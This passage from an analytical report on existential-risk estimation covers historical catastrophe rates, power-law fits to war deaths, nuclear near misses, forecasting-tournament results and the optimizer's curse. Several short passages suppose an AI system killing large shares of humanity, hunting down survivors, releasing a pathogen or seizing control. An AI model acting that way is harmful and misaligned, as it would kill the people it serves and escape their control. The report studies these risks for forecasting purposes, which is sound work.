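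Extinction would also destroy everything that might have come later, which changes the calculation. In Clancy's more realistic version, a year of science is worth roughly 2% to 3% of the world's wellbeing for one year. If the extra year of danger carries a 1 in 4,375 risk of extinction, as one group's forecasts imply, the pause is worthwhile if humanity's long-term future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present wellbeing. If the risk is 1 in 625,000, as another group's forecasts imply, the future has to be worth more than about 19,000 such years. The case for a pause therefore depends mainly on which forecasters are right and how much the long-term future is worth.

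The value of a pause also depends on what it would delay. If scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, a pause cannot postpone the danger and only sacrifices the benefits of science. If science will eventually supply the defences as well, a one-year pause before the dangerous period delays its start and end by a year without changing its length, while a pause during the period makes it longer. Pausing helps most if the defences come from a source it would not delay, and Clancy mentions AI developed outside universities as one possibility. Overall, Clancy sees about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction, but adds that the losses in that case could be large enough to determine whether faster science is worthwhile on balance.

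## Evidence from past catastrophes and near misses

Most of the numbers in the models so far are invented. History provides some real ones, because wars, famines and epidemics have repeatedly killed large shares of humanity, and researchers have identified dozens of occasions when a nuclear war might have begun. None of these events ended civilisation, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction. If disasters that kill 1% of humanity outnumber those that kill 10% by some steady ratio, the same pattern might hold for larger disasters, including those that would kill everybody.

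### Counting large disasters

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divides each death toll by the world population when the event began. It identifies 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of these killed at least 1% in less than a decade: 8 famines, 5 wars and 4 epidemics. Eleven of the seventeen have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years. Today a disaster of that size would kill at least 83 million people.

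Among disasters that kill more than 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed. A disaster that kills 10% should then happen about once in five centuries, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. Extending this relationship to 100%, which Steinhardt does not do, would put the chance of extinction at 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been less than one in a hundred million billion. Either disasters become rarer than this relationship predicts somewhere above 10%, or the risk of extinction has only recently become this high.

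The line also doesn't fit the records at the lower end. It predicts that a disaster killing 0.1% of humanity will occur every five years, but the records contain one only about every twelve years. Historians may have missed many of the smaller events, or the true curve may have a different shape. The records are certainly incomplete, since the recorded rate of every kind of disaster jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, including famines, which better farming should have made rarer.

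The decades since about 1960 have been calm. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. He thinks the improvement in food supply may last, but he is less sure about the peace, which he attributes to American dominance.

Many of these disasters had several causes. Famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and many of the rebellion's victims died of hunger and disease. The rebellion appears in the data twice, as a war and as a famine. The Black Death reached a Europe already weakened by famine. This is some evidence against treating dangers as independent.

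Steinhardt argues that the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above the historical rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He would look instead for inventions that resemble the causes of past catastrophes. Engineered pathogens reproduce themselves, as natural ones do, and nuclear weapons make the worst possible war worse. He expects AI to raise the rate because it can copy itself and might coordinate better than people can.

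This is a good argument against worrying about a typical invention. It is weaker against the possibility of a few extreme risks, since we would usually see a long list of harmless inventions even if a few possible ones were catastrophic. It also depends on how one assigns blame, because new weapons were partly responsible for the death tolls of the world wars.

Steinhardt leaves open whether years are the right unit for measuring how often disasters occur. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If the risk of disaster depended on these doublings rather than on years, disasters should now be far more frequent per decade than before. He sees no sign of this in the data, but has not examined it in detail.

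### The heavy tail of war deaths

Wars have the best records of any large disaster, and their sizes vary enormously. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which killed between 1,000 and 16.6 million people in battle. The larger ones fit a *power law*, in which

chance that a war kills at least *x* people ∝ *x*^−(α − 1)

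Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. Each tenfold increase in size therefore makes a war 10^0.53, or 3.4, times less likely. This slow decline is called a *heavy tail*, and human heights don't have one. If heights followed a similar distribution with the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

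In such a distribution, the rare, very large wars contribute most to the average death toll. Wars ten times as large are only 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about three times as much to the average as the band below it. The average would be infinite if death tolls had no upper limit, but world population sets one, as Cirillo and Taleb (2015) point out in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. After allowing for that limit in a record of 565 conflicts over two thousand years, they find that the true average is at least one and a half times the average of the wars that have happened.

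A heavy tail also makes it hard to tell whether a long peace means the risk of war has fallen. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated a world in which the odds of war never change, 62% of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The current peace would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck. If the odds stay constant, there is a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

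In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) propose that the tail is heavy because large wars mostly become large by escalating. A war's yearly deaths are about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. The yearly data on wars between states cover only 22 conflicts, all far smaller than a world war, so they cannot show where escalation would stop.

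In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin use a power law estimated by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, under which any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. If a new war starts every two years, the chance of one that size by 2100 is about 1.2%. They caution that other curves fit the same data about as well, that there have been few large wars, and that the curve could change shape at any point beyond the largest war on record. Public opposition or logistical difficulty might limit how large a war grows, but they doubt that a lack of destructive technology still would.

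### How the choice of curve decides the answer

Vasco Grilo tested how much depends on the curve. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he took the worst tenth of years between 1816 and 2014, measured by the share of humanity killed in war, and fitted 111 types of distribution to them. In a later analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he used a different record that runs from 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. The results include these:

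| Curve | Years covered | Yearly chance of extinction | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1816–2014 | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Generalised Pareto | 1816–2014 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best fits | 1816–2014 | 1 in 16 trillion | practically 0 |
| Highest of the close fits | 1816–2014 | 15.7% | nearly 100% |
| Power law | 1400–2000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 1400–2000 | 0.035% | 3.4% |
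| 95th percentile of all fits | 1400–2000 | about 5% | 99% |

The generalised Pareto is a more flexible family that includes the power law as a special case and can have an upper limit. In the first analysis, the power law gives a higher risk than the generalised Pareto. In the second, the power law gives practically no risk, while the generalised Pareto gives 3.4% a century. Grilo had changed the data and details of the fitting between the two analyses, and neither change has anything to do with how dangerous war is.

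Humanity's survival rules out the highest estimates of risk. Grilo points out that with a 5% risk every year, humanity's chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 would have been about 1 in 28 trillion. But with a risk of 0.035% a year, or 3.4% a century, the chance would have been 81%, so we cannot use humanity's survival to distinguish a risk that low from zero.

Averaging does not settle the question either. In the second analysis, the median of the fits is zero, while their ordinary mean is 0.59% a year, or 45% a century. The ordinary mean is appropriate when each hypothesis has a carefully chosen probability, but here it would give equal weight to every curve in a software library, including those that humanity's survival has already discredited.

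Grilo's own solution is to rely on the worst years. The tail appears to fall faster at the far end, and when he fits a power law to only the 32 worst years, his estimate of the yearly chance of extinction drops to about 1 in 110 billion. Clauset, whose comments Grilo quotes, says of the whole exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science." He objects that chance distorts the data most at the far end of the tail, where even data from a true power law will often seem to bend. He also says that Grilo's measure of fit is unsuitable for heavy tails.

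Grilo replies that the tail must bend eventually, since no war can kill more people than exist. But that limit is reached only at 100% and doesn't show that the curve bends long before then. The worst years also come from fewer separate wars than their number suggests. In the data from 1816 onward, at least twelve of the twenty or so years he fitted belong to the two world wars. In the longer record, the worst years fall in the early seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, but only after a correction for missing records that multiplies the known deaths of 1630 by nearly twelve. The scholar who compiled the data made that correction and called it little better than a wild guess.

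In the discussion of the earlier analysis, Stephen Clare accepts that his own estimate of about 1% this century was too high, but finds 1 in 16 trillion a year absurdly low. He argues that machine guns, bombs and globalisation changed the range of possible wars before 1945, and that newer weapons have changed it again. Grilo answers that weapons improved greatly after 1400 without any clear trend in the share of humanity that conflicts kill, perhaps because protection improved too. He presents his figure as a starting point that should be adjusted for what is known about present weapons. However, the only nuclear attacks in either record are those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the curves describe wars fought almost entirely with other weapons. A large nuclear or biological war might not follow them.

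### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they might help estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Turchin tries this in *What we could learn from the frequency of near misses*. Studies of industry find between 50 and 3,000 near misses for each accident, and he picks a ratio of 100. He judges that the world has about one near miss a year, counting nuclear alarms and dangerous epidemics together, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

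If there is one near miss a year and each has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 63%. If each has a 1 in 3,000 chance, it is 3%. Turchin prefers the 1 in 100 figure because the field with the most dangerous near misses will account for most of the total risk. A commenter objects that there are only two fields, nuclear and biological, and no particular reason to think that the figure is 1 in 100 for either. By also varying the number of near misses, the commenter gets anything from 0.2% to 63% for the chance of a nuclear winter in a century.

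The ratio of near misses to accidents is imprecise even in industry. Bridges, in *Gains from Getting Near Misses Reported*, supports a figure of about 100 near misses per accident in the chemical industry, but warns that definitions of a near miss are often vague and vary between sites. In this ratio, an accident is any event that does harm, and most accidents are far smaller than a global catastrophe. The nuclear equivalent might be one unintended explosion, which would not necessarily lead to war. If, hypothetically, only one in ten such accidents grew into a catastrophe, Turchin's 63% would fall to about 10%.

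Other commenters argue that the world has changed too much since the 1950s for Cold War incidents to be a guide, and that governments have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. Turchin guesses that only one nuclear near miss in ten is public. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the chance of escaping all of them was 55%. If there were 600 incidents, as Turchin's guess implies, it was 0.2%. Turchin suggests that humanity may have been that lucky, but surviving so many incidents is better evidence that each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war.

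Baum and colleagues decline to estimate a probability from their list because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain, who never came close to firing. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) conclude from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky, but another scholar cited by Baum and colleagues thinks that no incident since 1945 has come close to nuclear war.

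Estimates based on particular paths to war are no more precise. CRASSH's *Less Hollywood more car crash* cites the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the yearly chance of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02% to 0.5%, or between 2% and 39% over a century. The rate may be changing. In a discussion of *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a critic accepts that warning systems have probably become more reliable, but argues that China's move towards launching on warning of an attack raises the risk by at least 50%.

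### The missing smaller catastrophes

Some estimates of the risk from a single source, such as Toby Ord's for engineered pandemics, are around 3% per century. Sceptics reply that anything with a 3% chance of causing extinction should cause smaller catastrophes much more often, such as ones that kill 10% of humanity, and that nobody has seen any.

The strength of this argument depends on how many smaller catastrophes to expect for each extinction. Call that number *k*. At a constant rate, 3% per century is about 0.03% a year, so

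chance of no smaller catastrophe in *t* years = e^(−0.0003 × *k* × *t*)

For 80 quiet years, which is about as long as nuclear weapons have existed, the results are:

| Smaller catastrophes per extinction | Number expected in 80 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 24 | practically 0 |

Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 3% per century or negligible. After 80 years without a catastrophe, their probability that the risk is 3% should fall from 50% to 44% if they expect ten smaller catastrophes per extinction, and to 8% if they expect a hundred. The argument is stronger when several sources each carry a 3% risk. With three such sources, the chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is 49% at a ratio of ten and less than 0.1% at a ratio of a hundred.

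Known disasters suggest very different ratios of smaller catastrophes to extinctions. If Steinhardt's pattern continued up to extinction, there would be nine disasters that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity for each one that kills everyone. With Clauset's exponent for wars there would be only 2.4, and the chance of 80 years without such a disaster would be 94%. A heavier tail makes war look more dangerous, but it also means fewer small disasters for each large one, so the absence of smaller catastrophes is less reassuring. For asteroids the ratio may be much higher. Ord puts the chance of a collision in an average century at about 1 in 6,000 for asteroids one to ten kilometres across and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones, a ratio of 250 to 1.

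Some dangers may produce hardly any smaller catastrophes. An explosion that ignited the atmosphere would kill everyone or, if it failed to spread, almost no one. An AI system with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity might well be able to kill the rest. People would also probably notice any danger that often does limited harm, so a disproportionate share of the dangers that remain unknown may be all-or-nothing.

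Defenders of the argument reply that such cases are exceptions. Small epidemics have been much more common than large ones, and the first nuclear weapons destroyed two cities years before anyone had enough of them to threaten civilisation. AI could also do limited damage through human misuse, or if several systems of similar strength existed at once. On this view, the lack of smaller catastrophes is some evidence that unknown dangers are all-or-nothing and some evidence that they are unlikely.

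Critics also object that someone in 1944 could have used the same argument to wrongly dismiss nuclear weapons. Defenders answer that the argument lowers a probability without ruling anything out. A forecaster who correctly gives a rare event a small chance each year will still see one happen eventually.

The assumption of a constant rate is a more serious problem. Small engineered pandemics become likely only once many people can engineer pathogens, so most of the past 80 years provide little evidence about them. Suppose the extinction risk from engineered pathogens doubles every ten years and adds up to 3% over the coming century. Even with a hundred smaller catastrophes for each extinction, the expected number over the past 80 years is only about 0.003, so their absence is almost no evidence against that estimate. The argument therefore works best against high estimates for dangers that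 have existed for decades at roughly their present strength. It will also become more useful for engineered pathogens if more people become able to make them and the smaller catastrophes still don't occur.

For familiar natural disasters, researchers can measure the ratios of small disasters to large ones instead of assuming them. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates the probability of catastrophic earthquakes from the rate of smaller ones, because death tolls from earthquakes follow a power law. This works because small earthquakes are frequent and the processes behind them change little from one century to the next. There have also been enough small wars and epidemics to estimate rough ratios, up to about the size of the worst on record. *Extinction of the human species* observes that extinction would require something either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented.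 A technology that nobody has invented has caused no small disasters to count, and the ratios for wars or epidemics apply to it only if it does harm in a similar way.

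## Evidence from forecasts and expert estimates

The only numbers available for technologies that do not exist yet are people's judgements. Philosophers, forecasters and specialists have published many such judgements, which give a rough picture of how difficulty is distributed, although few measure hazard directly.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of many dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He counts extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes.

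| Source of risk | Chance in a century | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

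Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers together add about 1 in 10,000, and Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6. The first four rows account for 98% of the sum, and no estimate falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the figure for AI were three times too high and the figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be 11 times as risky as nuclear war.

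Each of these estimates combines the chance that a technology arrives with its hazard, the chance that it then destroys civilisation. A 10% estimate for AI could mean that dangerous AI is certain to arrive and has a moderate hazard of 10%, or that it has a 12.5% chance of arriving and an extreme hazard of 80%. Nuclear weapons already exist, so Ord's 0.1% is close to their hazard over one century.

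### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

Forecasts that give separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction are more informative. The best known come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-run questions (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

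The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Hadshar reports the forecasts for AI and most of the superforecasters' other figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives those for nuclear weapons, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals. The experts' figures for engineered pathogens appear in a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

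| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biology experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
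| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The last column is roughly the chance that a catastrophe goes on to cause extinction, which corresponds to resilience failing in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers. Each figure is one median divided by another, so it need not match any single person's view. Medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts for named causes total 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes.

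For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' figures imply about 53 smaller catastrophes for each extinction, and the experts' figures about 14. Extending the historical pattern of war deaths gave only 2.4, so both groups think nuclear war is much less likely to kill everyone than that pattern implies. Their reasons included that some populations are remote and that a war between great powers would probably strike mostly the Northern Hemisphere. They disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

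For AI, the figures imply only three to five smaller catastrophes per extinction, though this still means both groups expect at least three quarters of AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the ratio is this low because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, which a virus or a bomb cannot do. Some forecasters replied that an AI would have little reason to make the large effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, the median respondent gave a 5% chance both to superintelligent AI killing a billion people and to it causing extinction, as if any AI catastrophe that large would kill everyone.

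The two groups differ most about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' estimates imply 79 smaller catastrophes for each extinction, while the experts' estimates imply two. Williams notes that both groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific events such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks. The experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or they may not have connected their overall estimates with their forecasts for specific events. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey, so their ratio is weak evidence.

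### The Metaculus forecasts

Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, used forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. They cover the chance of losing more than 10% and more than 95% of the world's population this century:

| Cause | Loss over 10% | Loss over 95% | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 75% |
| Nanotechnology | 1.0% | 0.4% | 44% |
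| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Climate change and geoengineering | 1.6% | 0.02% | 1% |

AI, synthetic biology and nuclear war are equally likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity in these forecasts. But three quarters of the AI catastrophes would kill at least 95% of people, compared with 4% of the nuclear ones. The forecasts are not fully consistent, however. Grilo points out that the 7.2% chance of losing over 95% of humanity to AI is higher than the 4.2% chance of losing that many to any cause.

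To estimate the chance of extinction, Grilo added guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez about whether survivors would recover. For example, Rodriguez would put the chance of extinction at 10% to 30% if 99.99% of people died and the survivors faced ruined infrastructure and a severe but temporary change in the climate. Grilo's estimates are 2.8% for AI, 0.3% for nuclear war and 0.2% for synthetic biology.

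These figures are too high on Grilo's own assumptions. He treats all population losses between 95% and 100% as equally likely, so nearly all of them would leave at least 800,000 survivors. Yet he gives losses in this range an average extinction risk of 25% to 55%, depending on the damage, apparently because he averaged the risks at the two ends of the range, even though the risk rises steeply only near 100%. Averaging over the whole range gives 0.2% to 14%, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 0.4% for AI, 0.16% for nuclear war and 0.005% for synthetic biology. The figure for AI is almost the same as the superforecasters'. Grilo's higher figures could still be right if real losses would cluster close to 100%.

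Metaculus users have remained more worried about AI than about any other threat. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and AI accounted for about three percentage points of that.

### Forecasts that assume the technology arrives

A forecast comes closer to measuring a technology's hazard if it assumes that the technology exists. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%.

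Most of these forecasters would therefore class AI as a moderate or mild risk. But they forecast only extinction, and the hazard also includes the permanent crippling of humanity. Some people who expect AI to seize control think it would keep many humans alive, so the hazard could be well above the chance of extinction. Individual views also vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

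The newest comparable survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimate rises to 10%, out of a 15% chance of catastrophe from any cause. The institute reports no forecast of extinction. If extinction were still a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as in the AI experts' 2022 forecasts, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

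In the same survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster saw 70%. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The experts therefore expect AI to do limited damage well before it kills a tenth of humanity, if it ever does. Some forecasters thought this earlier damage would prompt protective rules in time.

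Comparable new figures for biology are harder to find. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill over 100,000 people. The tournament's death threshold for a catastrophe is about 8,000 times higher, so those forecasts can't be used to calculate the same ratio.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

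Individual forecasts vary far more than the medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that, among participants who gave nonzero answers, one in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below about 1 in a million. The lowest nonzero answer was about 1 in 100 billion. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so their general outlook may affect their answers as much as their knowledge of each technology does.

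Estimates also depend on who is asked. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median was about 50%.

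Wording can have an even larger effect. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expects experts and superforecasters to be less affected by the wording, but nobody in the discussion could cite a test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median forecast dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating all labour or about machines that can do most human jobs.

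Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources of such estimates. They found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. They graded each method informally, and the examples here match their grades to sources discussed in this report:

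| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Ord | Low to medium | Very low |
| Simple survey | 2023 survey of AI researchers | Medium | Low |
| Prediction platform | Metaculus | Medium | Low |
| Toy model | RobertHarling's urn | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion | 2022 tournament | Medium to high | Medium |

Toy models are not necessarily more objective than opinions. Beard and colleagues mention two teams that used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues rate adapting detailed scientific models, such as those for climate and asteroids, highly for both rigour and handling of uncertainty, but no such model exists for a technology that hasn't been invented.

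For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has since used Delphi with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those kinds include fraud and loss of privacy, so "catastrophic" presumably covers much less than the death of a tenth of humanity. The 2026 panel's median expert gave that outcome at most a 1% chance by 2030. Even with a better method such as Delphi, the two estimates can't be compared directly if they cover different outcomes.

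### Why the top of a ranking is probably too high

In a ranking of uncertain estimates, those at the top tend to be there partly because they are too high. This is known as the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% but an estimate of 2%, while another has a true probability of 1% and an estimate of 1.1%. The first ranks higher only because its estimate has a larger error.

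A critic of existential risk estimates has simulated how much the top-ranked threat could be overestimated. The simulation draws the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, in which threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. It then multiplies each probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat is over 50,000 times too high. In one run, a threat with an estimated probability of 6.6% had a true probability of 0.00002%.

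A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Measure everything in factors of ten, and suppose that the true risks have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, both with bell-curve distributions. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). The highest of them typically lies *z* standard deviations above the mean, where *z* is about 1.5 for ten threats and 2.5 for a hundred. On average, a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that distance is error, so

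overestimate of the top threat ≈ *z* × σ²/√(σ² + τ²) factors of ten

The critic's power law has a τ of only 0.43, since nine threats in ten lie within a factor of ten of the minimum. The first row of this table uses that value:

| Spread of true risks (τ) | Size of errors (σ) | Overestimate, 10 threats | Overestimate, 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2 | 1,000 times | 80,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 150 times | 3,500 times |
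| 2 | 1 | 5 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |

The headline factor therefore depends on assuming that the threats are similar and the errors very large. The critic justifies the power law by pointing out that it fits the sizes of earthquakes, wars and other disasters, and admits that this is the weakest part of the argument. Each of those patterns describes events of one kind, but the ranking covers different kinds of threat. The simulation also starts with tiny risks. An estimate can be 50,000 times too high only if the true probability is below 1 in 50,000.

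The size of the errors is also open to dispute. The critic infers it from the spread of individual estimates, but combining many people's judgements reduces independent errors. If 25 forecasters each had an independent error with a σ of 2 orders of magnitude, averaging their estimates on a log scale would reduce the σ to 0.4. Averaging would not remove shared errors, and the critic expects many of these because researchers in this field influence each other and discussion in the 2022 tournament changed few minds.

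Different groups keep putting AI, nuclear war and pandemics at the top, which is one objection to the claim that rankings are mostly noise. The critic replies that a small community may have copied an early mistake. The superforecasters also ranked AI first for extinction, and few of them had any apparent link to that community. But they chose from a short list that the organisers had drawn up, so their agreement is only partly independent.

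Another reply is that careful estimators already correct for the curse if they start by assuming that most threats are minor and adjust their estimates only partly when the evidence is uncertain. The critic found no sign that people who estimate existential risks do this. By contrast, the charity evaluator GiveWell divided one estimate by about eight because it relied on a single trial.

The curse also affects comparisons between technologies. When the critic gave speculative threats, which made up half the total, errors ten times as large as those for well-understood threats, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. If AI estimates are much more error-prone, part of that gap could be due to error. Independent errors spread estimates out,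 so the true distribution of difficulty is probably narrower than it appears in Ord's table.

### What scoring can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

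Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individually, they beat members of the public but not two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule could produce a forecast for a technology that does not exist yet. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about extinction, so the results don't show which group to trust about extinction.

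The surprises in AI are a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, which raises any risk estimate that assumed they would probably not arrive this century. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous such systems would be once they exist. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction if extinction happens, and survival is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose someone considers the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the odds in favour of the lower figure become 99.62 to 97, so its probability rises only from 50% to 50.7%. Humanity would have to survive about 112 such periods, or nearly 9,000 years, for the odds in favour of the lower figure to reach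 20 to 1.

The organisers tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth (only five people) and 3% for the whole group. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's forecasts, which may only show that they know one another's views well.

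Forecasts of catastrophe are somewhat easier to test, because survivors could compare them with the outcome. If AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2100, that outcome would favor the experts' forecast of 12% over the superforecasters' 2.13% by a factor of 5.6. If it did not, the outcome would favor the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

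## What the urn models leave out

Most of the urn calculations can't allow for defences, treaties or foresight, which forecasters can consider when they estimate a risk. They treat inventions as independent draws that nobody can inspect beforehand, and they give each one a hazard that never changes. Critics have challenged all of these assumptions, and several earlier results depend on them.

### Inventions that protect against other inventions

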